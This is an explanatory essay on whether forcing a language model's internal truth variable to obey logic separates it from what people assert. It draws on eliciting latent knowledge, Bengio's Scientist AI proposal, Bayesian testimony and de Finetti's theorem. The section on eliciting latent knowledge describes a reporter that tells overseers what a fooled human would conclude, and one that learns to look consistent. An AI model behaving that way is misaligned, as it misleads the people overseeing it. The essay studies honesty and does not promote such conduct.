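# Does logical consistency make a learned truth variable differ from what people assert?

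## Truth, assertion and the idea of using logic to separate them

A computer system trained on human writing learns from what people have said, which is often wrong. Separating truth from assertion means getting the system to output the probability that a statement is true rather than the probability that someone would make it. One proposed method is to require a quantity inside the system to obey the rules of logic. Because people contradict one another but facts do not, this requirement should move the quantity away from what people say and towards what is true. The proposal draws on probability theory, the study of how neural networks represent information, and research into keeping advanced AI systems honest.

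### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next token over and over across an enormous collection of documents, and the training procedure adjusts its internal weights so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the resulting model to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

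In training, a language model's penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose writers of a certain kind answer a question "yes" in a fraction *a* of cases and "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" the probability *q*, its average penalty is −*a* log *q* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* equals *a*. The model therefore scores best by matching how often writers give each answer, whether or not the writers are right. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, also distinguishes the probability of a continuation, which a language model estimates, from the probability that a claim is true.

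Good prediction also depends on knowing who is speaking. A model that can tell a physics textbook from an astrology column will predict both better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as a process in which models learn to simulate many characters. A persona is a speaker or character with its own opinions that a model can represent or imitate. Knowing facts helps prediction too, since competent authors mostly write true things about their subject. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that ordinary training can produce internal representations related to truth while also teaching a model to repeat common errors.

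*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these repeated errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. It distinguishes them from plain incompetence, as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the right answer is 152,643). A better grasp of the training text should fix that sort of mistake, but not a false answer that many writers give. On the paper's 817 questions, all of which some people get wrong, the largest models of the day were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had removed a number of questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which may exaggerate the pattern. The results are now out of date, but the scoring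 rule still creates the incentive behind them.

### Activations, probes and latent variables

Researchers can inspect a model's activations as well as its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer while it processes a text. For a text *x*, the activations at one layer form a vector φ(*x*). A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from that vector. Probes are usually linear, with the form *p*(*x*) = σ(θ·φ(*x*) + *b*). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight from θ, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers normally fit the weights on labelled examples, such as statements they already know to be true or false. If the probe then does well on new statements, it has found information about truth in the activations, though the model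 may not use that information when it produces text.

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that must be inferred from what it helps explain, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. The truth of a statement is latent for a system that sees only documents. The documents record who said what, and a statement's truth is one possible reason someone said it.

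A truth variable (sometimes called a "truth latent") is a quantity inside a model that is meant to give the probability that a statement is true of the world. An assertion variable represents how often people assert a statement, or who asserts it.

The old claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains shows how truth and assertion can differ. The McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?* (2024) explains that this is a myth. The whole brain is in use every day, and it consumes 20 per cent of the body's calories despite being about 2 per cent of its weight. A good truth variable should therefore give the claim a probability near zero whoever is speaking, while the value of an assertion variable can change with the speaker. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, surveyed 3,877 people in the United States online. The statement was marked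 true by 36 per cent of the general public, 33 per cent of educators and 14 per cent of people who had taken many courses on the brain. The belief persists. Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, report that 72.8 per cent of 269 university teachers in Ecuador agreed that people use only a small part of the brain. This figure is not directly comparable with the American ones, because the sample was self-selected and the statement was looser. Survey answers are also only a rough guide to what text asserts, because a web page that mentions the 10 per cent claim may well have been written to debunk it.

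Following the majority would give the right result here, at least in the American survey, where most people rejected the myth, but it fails elsewhere in the same survey. There, 93 per cent of the public and 78 per cent of the group with the most neuroscience training agreed that individuals learn better in their preferred "learning style", a statement that Macdonald and colleagues score as false. A truth variable therefore cannot be a tally of opinion, even informed opinion.

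### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a model contains a truth variable, extracting it is hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard account of why. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera will show next. People then choose the actions whose predicted video looks reassuring. The video may look reassuring because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from a tampered camera, its computation must somehow take the tampering into account. The report says that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense.

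The obvious remedy is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the right answers in simple cases where they can see what happened, and hope that the reporter carries on answering correctly in cases they cannot follow. Two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

- The *direct translator* works from the predictor's internal variables. It finds the ones that bear on where the diamond is and converts them into an answer in human terms.
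- The *human simulator* works from the predicted video. It computes what a person who watched that video would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can check, so the training data don't favour either one. If the human labellers make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the evidence would fool a person, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

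The argument also applies if a library replaces the video. The direct translator then reports a truth variable, while the human simulator reports an assertion variable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a statistical version of the difficulty in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He says that a modeller can safely query a variable when training supplied examples of its values, but that there may be no such examples for a latent variable.

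### Three kinds of consistency

Logic is attractive here because it needs no labels. We can know that a statement and its denial cannot both be true without knowing whether the statement is true. This research relies mainly on three such relations, and the brain myth can illustrate each.

*Negation consistency* requires opposite judgments on a statement and its denial. If "People use only 10 per cent of their brains" is false, then "It is not the case that people use only 10 per cent of their brains" is true.

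*Paraphrase consistency* requires the same judgment on two sentences with the same meaning, so "People leave nine-tenths of their brains unused" must be judged the same way as the original.

*Entailment consistency* concerns pairs of statements in which the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. For example, "People use only 10 per cent of their brains" entails "People use less than half of their brains", so anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The reverse does not hold, because if people used 40 per cent, the second would be true and the first false.

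True/false judgments are *consistent* if they could all hold together in some possible world. Probabilities need a different word, because a judgment of 0.7 is neither a yes nor a no. Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability, and for the three relations above this comes to two rules:

- P(*s*) + P(not *s*) = 1.
- If *s* entails *t*, then P(*s*) ≤ P(*t*).

The rule for paraphrases follows from the second of these. Two paraphrases entail each other, so their probabilities must be equal. Both notions concern how judgments fit together, and judgments that fit together can still be wrong. For example, someone who gives the brain myth a probability of 0.9 and its denial 0.1 is coherent, even though the myth is false.

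A consistency constraint turns such rules into a penalty. For negation, the penalty might be [P(*s*) + P(not *s*) − 1]². The penalty is 0.04 for a model that gives a statement 0.7 and its denial 0.5, and zero for one that gives 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers can apply the penalty during training, which changes the model. They can also leave the model unchanged and search its activations for a quantity that already satisfies the rule, as Burns and colleagues do with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of fitting a probe without labels.

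### The claim in four steps

The case for using logic to separate truth from assertion runs as follows:

1. People contradict one another.
2. A record of their assertions is therefore inconsistent.
3. The truth is consistent.
4. So a variable that is forced to be consistent must leave assertion behind.

People contradict each other even in Wikipedia, where editors try to remove inconsistencies. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 per cent of the sample. This is a lower bound, since the system can miss conflicts. In one case, an article dates a French ducal title to 1515, while a table elsewhere puts its creation 23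 years earlier. In a larger collection the team assembled, more than half of the contradictions were numerical discrepancies, and 42 per cent of those were off by one. Such slips are very different from the shared misconceptions that make assertion a bad guide to truth. When a misconception is widely shared, like the belief in learning styles, which 93 per cent of the public holds, a logical method has few contradictions to work with.

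Whether the record is inconsistent depends on how it is worded. "The title dates from 1515" and "The title dates from 1492" cannot both be true, but "The article gives 1515" and "The table gives 1492" can both be true, and they are. Each sentence in the second pair describes a communication act. It records that a source said something and leaves open whether what it said is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a design that stores most of its data in this form and treats the truth of what was said as a latent variable.

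The truth is consistent as a matter of logic, and few would dispute this for clear-cut statements. It is less clear for vague statements, such as "the brain is mostly idle", and for sentences whose truth changes with time and place.

If the argument is wrong, the mistake is almost certainly in its conclusion. Burns and colleagues support the conclusion by holding that truth has a structure which few other features inside a language model are likely to share. The frequency of a sentence in text certainly lacks this structure. Writers repeat the slogan about 10 per cent far more often than they write "less than half", which breaks the entailment rule. But the share of people who would agree with a sentence if asked is also an assertion variable, and it is much less obvious that logic excludes it. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters whose answers are inconsistent across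 many different situations. They saw some promise in this, because answering honestly might be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent everywhere. They also suspected that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They describe their own argument as far from watertight.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this conclusion. Probability theory can settle which variables a given set of constraints excludes, and whether any assertion variable satisfies them. Training small models from scratch on text with known contradictions tests whether a truth variable forms, and under what conditions, since the experimenter decides which statements are true. Probes of existing models can show whether the features that track truth respect negation and entailment. Experimenters can also plant an opinion or a persona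 in the text and see whether a search for consistency finds that instead. The most direct test is to train models under a consistency constraint. Their accuracy should rise along with their consistency, and it should rise most where people are commonly mistaken. Forecasts by people and machines allow a similar comparison between how coherent a forecaster's probabilities were and how close they came to what happened.

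## The argument that contradictory testimony needs a truth behind it

Bengio and colleagues make the fullest case that contradictory testimony can lead a system to the truth. Their Scientist AI design centres on a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Besides being consistent, the Predictor must explain why people said what they said. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a contradictory record will usually have to include the facts people were talking about.

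The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Every candidate account of how the world works starts with a prior probability, which is higher for shorter accounts. Each account then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the data. The posterior probability of a statement is the average of all the accounts' answers, weighted by each account's updated probability.

### Contextualization

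Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites the raw text as a list of records and gives each record one of two labels:

- A *factual statement* reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven result.
- A *communication act* carries the name of its source, the place and the date.

Anything doubtful goes into the second category. When the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, the dataset records that the website said this in 2025. The dataset can record remarks that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", the same way.

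This relabelling removes the contradictions that a logical method needs. A model could store all the communication acts without evaluating who was right. The contradictions return only when the model has to evaluate whether the recorded claims are true.

The border between factual statements and communication acts is also less clear than their definitions suggest. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio counts even the claims of scientific papers as communication acts. Yet LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements and then reported them. Each factual statement is supposed to serve as an anchor, with its truth value fixed by something other than testimony, but an anchor that is labelled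 true because experts agree on it is itself testimony.

The same problem came up when Bengio discussed a first, rough version of the system on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested starting with facts that 99.9 per cent of people would accept, and Bengio answered that the overall sketch was "exactly the plan". Such a list would probably contain few errors, but it would leave out true statements that many people reject, which best separate a truth variable from an assertion variable.

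### Putting the truth of each claim into the explanation

Requirement 4.6 of the paper reintroduces the contradictions. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted a claim *x*, the Explainer must include the truth of *x* among its proposals. It can also propose other statements, such as ones about the speaker's motives or culture.

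For a speaker A, the probability of the record then has two parts:

P(A said *x*) = P(A said *x* | *x*) · P(*x*) + P(A said *x* | not *x*) · P(not *x*)

Training adjusts these quantities to make the observed records likely. The model uses the same P(*x*) to explain every record about *x*, so the value cannot vary by speaker. If one source asserts *x* and another denies it, the model must assign *x* a single probability and attribute at least one of the statements to error or dishonesty.

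The formula also shows that A's testimony gives no information about *x* if A is equally likely to assert *x* whether it is true or false. The two conditional probabilities are then equal, and P(*x*) drops out. Requirement 4.6 guarantees that the model takes the truth of each claim into account, but how much evidence testimony provides about that truth depends on how closely people's assertions follow the facts.

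This matters most where direct measurements are rare. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in psychology, history and questions about what people want, communication acts are usually the only data. Requirement 4.6 gives the Predictor practice assigning probabilities to factual statements in those fields, even though nobody can supply the right answers.

### Why the variable should mean what its label says

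A variable labeled "*x* is true" could still come to represent something else, such as how popular *x* is. Bengio and colleagues respond in Remark 4.7 that they expect the variable to get its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions, measurements and statements by many authors at many times. The same words also name both the variable and the content of the reported claim, so using one meaning for both is the most compact way to represent the data.

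Suppose the variable for "This compound is toxic" tracked whether newspapers call the compound toxic. It would explain newspaper articles well but do worse on laboratory results, hospital records and documents written before newspapers covered the compound, and the model would need a separate correction for each. Since the prior favours short accounts, a variable with a deviant meaning has to predict the data better to make up for the length these corrections add.

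In Assumption 4.10, Bengio and colleagues claim more broadly that, given enough data, the most probable accounts of the world will typically give facts a central role. They argue that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, which in turn cause what they say. One fact about a compound can therefore explain statements in many settings, whereas an account built only from statements must treat each setting separately. They add that facts constrain one another, so fixing one affects how plausible many others are, whereas people can make assertions that contradict each other.

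This distinguishes facts from individual utterances, but it is much less clear that it distinguishes facts from widely shared opinions. "Most people believe that pupils learn better in their preferred learning style" is also a single hypothesis that can explain statements in many settings, including paraphrases and translations. Because so many people hold that belief, the hypothesis may explain their statements better than the truth does. Bengio uses this kind of hypothesis too. He told 80,000 Hours that even if a lot of people said the Earth was flat, the model could find a better explanation, which is that they form a group with shared false beliefs. The Predictor must therefore represent both facts and opinions and attach the label "*x* is true" to the right one. Measurements can settle which is which for the shape of the Earth, but no such check exists for many topics.

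The mathematics also builds in only limited logic. The Predictor's formal query language has operators for "not" and "and", but each ordinary sentence has its own true/false variable, so the model has to learn when one English sentence entails another. Bengio and colleagues state that they do not handle logical constraints natively and that in practice the Predictor will never be perfectly coherent.

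### A worked example

Suppose a town has lost the records of when its bridge opened. Let *p* be "The bridge opened before 1900" and *q* be "The bridge opened before 1950". Since *p* entails *q*, there are three possibilities: both are true, only *q* is true, or neither is. Assume that these are equally likely at the start, so P(*p*) is one third, and that each resident answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

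A resident affirms *p* with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each affirmation therefore multiplies the odds on *p* by 7/3, and each denial divides them by 7/3. If seven of ten residents affirm *p* and three deny it, the denials cancel three of the affirmations and four remain. The odds rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, and P(*p*) becomes 0.94.

Now eight other residents answer the question about *q*, and only two say it is true. By the same arithmetic, their answers multiply the odds that *q* is false by 29.6. If *q* is false, *p* must be false too, so P(*p*) falls to 0.49. The table gives the relative weight of each possibility, and P(*p*) is the first weight in a row divided by the sum of that row.

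| Evidence | Before 1900 | 1900 to 1949 | 1950 or later | P(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 of 10 affirm *p* | 29.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| The same, and 2 of 8 affirm *q* | 29.6 | 1 | 29.6 | 0.49 |
| 7 of 10 affirm *p*, but the seven copied one source | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

An assertion variable that tracked the share of speakers asserting *p* would stay at 0.7 after the second group spoke. The shares, 0.7 for *p* and 0.25 for *q*, are also incoherent as probabilities, because *p* entails *q* and so cannot be more probable than *q*. The posterior probabilities are 0.49 for *p* and 0.51 for *q*. If *q* had been about a different bridge, the second group's answers would have left P(*p*) at 0.94, so the entailment is what makes answers about *q* evidence about *p*.

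The last row has no reports about *q*, and the seven residents who affirmed *p* all got their answer from the same guidebook. Their answers now count as one report against three independent denials, and P(*p*) is 0.08. The same seven affirmations and three denials produced 0.94 earlier. Both probabilities are coherent, and they differ because of an assumption about how the speakers got their answers.

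The assumed accuracy matters just as much. Suppose a local legend makes each of the ten residents wrong 70 per cent of the time. Seven affirmations then lower P(*p*) to 0.02, but a model that assumes ordinary accuracy still assigns it 0.94. A model makes the same error with a common misconception if it assumes that the people repeating it are as accurate as usual.

A model can sometimes infer that people have copied. Suppose the seven belong to one historical society, and the model starts with even odds that they share a source. Seven people using one guidebook would always give the same answer, which seven independent speakers would rarely do, so Bayes's rule puts the probability of copying at 0.99 and P(*p*) at 0.09. This is a small example of Bengio's flat-Earth explanation. P(*p*) is low only because three independent people disagreed. If all ten residents had copied the guidebook and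 affirmed *p*, P(*p*) would be 0.54, the same as after hearing one person.

### When agreement makes a story more likely

Philosophers have long debated whether claims are more likely to be true because they fit together. They call this fit "coherence", which is different from obeying the axioms of probability. C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), gave the classic example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story highly probable even though nobody would trust any one of them.

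Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), argues that such agreement adds support only if the witnesses are independent and each report carries at least some weight alone. In the bridge case, if one report multiplies the odds by *L*, then *n* independent reports multiply them by *L* to the power *n*. If the reports carry no weight alone, *L* is 1, and any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. If the witnesses copied one another, all their reports together multiply the odds by *L* only once.

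Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), reach a more general result about fit. Suppose independent and equally reliable witnesses each report one of *n* claims. Let *aᵢ* be the prior probability that exactly *i* of the claims are false, and let *x* be a witness's chance of affirming a false claim divided by the chance of affirming a true one. Then

P(all the claims are true | the reports) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *aₙxⁿ*)

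Two sets of three claims illustrate the consequence. They have the same prior chance of being entirely true, but their possible errors are distributed differently.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With very reliable witnesses (*x* = 0.1), set A is more probable after the reports, at 0.87 against 0.82 for set B. With witnesses who are right 70 per cent of the time (*x* = 3/7), set B is slightly more probable, at 0.40 against 0.39. A measure of how well the claims fit together doesn't depend on the witnesses, so it ranks the sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no such measure can guarantee that the better-fitting set is the more probable one, even when everything else is equal.

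Defenders of coherence have two good replies. Staffan Angere, in *The Defeasible Nature of Coherentist Justification* (2007), accepts the impossibility results but argues that coherence can still be a useful, though fallible, sign of probability. Michael Huemer, in *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), rejects some of the results' assumptions and describes conditions under which two sources with no individual credibility can support each other.

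A police line-up with ten suspects, one of them guilty, shows how this is possible. Two witnesses are either both honest and always name the culprit, or both accomplices who each separately name an innocent person at random. The chance that they are honest is 0.1. If one witness accuses a suspect, the suspect's probability of guilt stays at 0.1. If both witnesses name the same suspect, it rises to 0.5, because accomplices seldom pick the same innocent person. Their agreement is evidence that they are honest as well as that the suspect is guilty.

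This helps Scientist AI because the Predictor has to estimate how reliable its sources are, and it can use the name and date on each communication act to do so. But the method depends on there being many ways to be wrong. On a single yes-or-no question, two witnesses who are both wrong must give the same answer, so we can't tell from their agreement whether they are honest. Scientist AI faces this problem because each of its statements is either true or false. Long documents partly make up for this, since independent liars are unlikely to invent the same details. A popular misconception is harder to expose, because the people who hold it often learned the details from each other.

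### Open problems and proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues present their claims about facts and meaning as assumptions that need testing, and they call their supporting arguments informal. They also list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm for it. This gap is serious because contextualization determines which statements become anchors and how much information the Predictor gets about each source. A system that did not track which articles copied the same press release would make the mistake in the bridge example.

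Their accuracy argument is limited too, since it aims to show only that the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. They also define honesty in terms of the posterior, as reporting it without any strategic purpose. A Predictor could be honest in this sense and still give a false statement a probability of 0.94.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge remains partly open too. The latent variables are English sentences, so people can ask about them directly instead of searching a network's activations for an unlabelled truth variable. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might also contain beliefs that never appear as sentences. Bengio says the system may fail to report something it has learned, but with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers. He considers this sufficient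 for safety because a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He has arguments against this but cannot rule it out completely. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This test would catch a variable that had come to mean something bizarre, but it would be less useful against a drift from "true" to "generally accepted", since ordinary language models learn from what people generally accept. As a fallback, the paper argues that weak evidence about meaning should make the Predictor less certain, and that scattered errors of meaning would not add up to a dangerous plan.

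Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes from a fixed dataset. Two things can occur together because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and the usual way to tell which is to intervene. This doubt applies to Assumption 4.10, which depends on facts causing beliefs. The design partly addresses it by ruling out causes that come after their effects, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Such records should help more with questions about medicines and machines than with whether people believe something because it is true or because their parents told them.

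In Remark 4.12, Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for a working system:

- Inspect the Explainer's proposals to see whether facts really play a central role in them.
- Compare the answers to "Is *x* true?" and "Did someone say *x*?" across many contexts.
- Check that answers survive paraphrase and translation, and that they respect entailments and contradictions.
- Query factual statements in fields where training supplied mostly communication acts.

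Comparing the two kinds of question would expose a Predictor that only repeated its sources. The paraphrase and entailment tests would expose careless reasoning, but a Predictor could pass them by reporting a popular opinion that was logically consistent. The last test would be most informative if it used questions that experimenters can answer by measurement, but for which the training data contains only testimony, most of it wrong. A truth variable and an assertion variable would then give different answers, and the experimenters would know which was right.

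LawZero described the work as a new mathematical framework in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, the press release that announced the paper on 2 July 2026. The paper contains no experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and to fine-tune existing models on contextualized data. The mathematical guarantees would not cover the fine-tuned models, but Bengio hopes to show that these models become more honest without losing ability. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026).

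## What consistency alone can rule out

The Bayesian argument depends on assumptions about speakers, such as how accurate they are and whether they copy one another. Many proposals for finding truth inside a neural network make no such assumptions and require only that some quantity obey the rules of logic. A theorem about probability specifies exactly which quantities do, and they include both the truth and the average opinion of any group of consistent people.

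### De Finetti's theorem

For a short list of statements, we can write down every combination of true and false that could hold in some possible world. "The bridge opened before 1900" and "The bridge opened before 1950" allow three combinations: (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where 1 means true and 0 means false. The combination (1, 0) is impossible, because a bridge that opened before 1900 also opened before 1950.

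The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite list of statements are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the consistent combinations. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three combinations, for example, give

0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (0.6, 0.9).

Giving the first statement 0.6 and the second 0.9 is therefore coherent. No weights can give the first 0.95 and the second 0.55, because every combination that adds to the first number adds just as much to the second.

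Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give a short proof that probabilities are coherent exactly when they are weighted averages of 1s and 0s, with the same weights for every statement. If the probabilities are coherent, each possible combination of truth values has some probability of being the real one, and a statement's probability is the total for the combinations in which it is true. That total is an average of 1s (true) and 0s (false), weighted by the combinations' probabilities. Conversely, any set of weights can serve as the probabilities of the combinations, so the averages it produces are coherent.

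Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, illustrates the result geometrically for a statement and its negation. The only consistent combinations are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. For the two statements about the bridge, the coherent pairs fill a triangle with the three consistent combinations at its corners, and incoherent pairs lie outside it.

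The theorem doesn't specify what the weights represent. They could be a forecaster's probabilities that the bridge opened in each period. They could also be shares of the town's residents, if 60 per cent think it opened before 1900, 30 per cent between 1900 and 1949, and 10 per cent later. The shares who accept the two statements are then 0.6 and 0.9, the same numbers as before. Since one forecaster's uncertainty and a survey of people who are all certain can produce identical figures, no test of coherence can tell them apart.

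### Three authors who disagree

Suppose three historians write about the town. Let *p* now be "The railway reached the town by 1890" and *q* be "The bridge opened before 1900". The historians also discuss "*p* implies *q*", which in elementary logic is false only if *p* is true and *q* is false.

Author A accepts all three statements. Author B thinks the railway came by 1890 but the bridge opened later, so B accepts *p* and rejects the other two. Author C thinks both came after 1890, so C accepts only "*p* implies *q*", which is true whenever *p* is false.

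| | *p* | *p* implies *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Author B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Author C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority verdict | accept | accept | reject |
| Share who accept | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each author is consistent. The majority accepts *p* and "*p* implies *q*" but rejects *q*, which follows from them.

List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, a second finds no valid contract but conduct that would have breached one, and a third finds both a contract and a breach. Two of the three judges support each condition, yet two find the defendant not liable.

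List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any mix of consistent personal views, give everyone equal influence, and decide every statement by the same rule, based only on the votes on that statement. No such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of yes-or-no verdicts.

The shares in the last row of the table meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions. They avoid this result because they are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of verdicts. They are also coherent by de Finetti's theorem, because they are the equally weighted average of three consistent combinations. Coherence requires the probability of *q* to be at least the probability of *p* plus the probability of "*p* implies *q*" minus one. Here that minimum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is exactly the share for *q*.

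The four-step argument for logic therefore fails. The share of people who accept each statement is an assertion variable, and it stays coherent however much people disagree, provided each person is consistent and answers every question. This holds even though a list of everything A, B and C believe would be inconsistent.

Requiring yes-or-no verdicts would expose the contradiction in this case, but logic does not determine how to repair it. Reversing any one of the majority's verdicts would remove the contradiction. Reversing the verdict on *q* gives A's view, reversing the one on "*p* implies *q*" gives B's, and reversing the one on *p* gives C's. Choosing among them requires finding out when the railway and the bridge were built.

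### When majority verdicts are consistent

List and Pettit describe a condition under which a majority never contradicts itself. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every statement, so the majority's verdicts match one person's beliefs and are therefore consistent. Political opinions that follow a single left-to-right scale would fit this pattern.

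Requiring a large enough majority can also keep a group's accepted statements consistent. Suppose a group votes on *k* statements and accepts only those that win more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. Fewer than 1/*k* of the voters reject each accepted statement, so even if no voter rejects more than one, at least one voter accepts them all. The accepted statements must then be consistent if that voter's views are.

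In the American survey of beliefs about the brain, 93 per cent of the public accepted the misconception about learning styles. If fourteen claims were each that popular, each claim would have 7 dissenters in every 100 people. At most 98 people would then dissent from any of the claims, and at least two would accept all fourteen. If those people are consistent, the claims cannot contradict one another, even if every claim is false.

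Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, estimated how often a group would contradict itself by chance. Each simulated person began with a random but consistent view about which worlds were possible, then averaged it with similar views and rounded the result to a yes or no for each world. With two basic statements there are four possible worlds. If three people each believe in a different one, as A, B and C do, no world has more than a third of the group's support, so rounding rejects all four, which is inconsistent. When three people averaged only views fairly similar to their own, this happened in 24 of 3,375 possible starting positions, or 0.7 per cent. The chance that a person would end up with an inconsistent view stayed below 2 per cent in every case they calculated, and it fell with larger groups or more statements. Real opinions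 are not random, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a variable for majority opinion could often pass a consistency test.

### Where incoherence comes from

Incoherence can come from rounding opinions into majority verdicts, but also from people who contradict themselves. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example in which three judges estimate the chances of *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". Alice and Bob are coherent, but Chris gives *q* a probability of 0 and "*p* and *q*" 0.6. Averaging the three judges' estimates gives 0.27 for "*p* and *q*" and only 0.10 for *q*, so Chris's incoherence makes the average incoherent too.

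Language models can also contradict themselves in this way. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The model's answers were determined from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, and they were "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. We can reject that set of answers as inconsistent without knowing the right labels. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which GPT-5's answers followed the negation rule almost perfectly, and those answers would pass the same test whether or not they were accurate.

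The choice of rules also affects which errors a test can find. Li and colleagues studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that outputs probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from one by only 0.064 on average. But when exactly one of three labels had to apply, its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Jev gave each label slightly too much probability, and this error counts once in a negation test but three times in the sum of all three labels.

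The third source of incoherence can arise even when nobody is careless, because different groups discuss different statements. Suppose 100 writers on self-improvement discuss "People use only 10 per cent of their brains", and 60 affirm it. Another 50 writers, all specialists in neuroscience, discuss "People use less than half of their brains", and 5 affirm it. Every writer is consistent, but the shares in the text are 0.6 and 0.1, which is incoherent because the first statement entails the second.

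Now suppose someone asks all 150 writers about both statements. The 60 believers accept both, the 5 specialists accept only the second, and everyone else rejects both. The shares become 60/150 and 65/150, or 0.40 and 0.43. These shares are coherent, even though nobody has learned anything about the brain. A consistency constraint could have the same effect inside a model, ruling out a variable for how often writers affirm a statement but not a variable for how many people in a fixed group would affirm it if asked.

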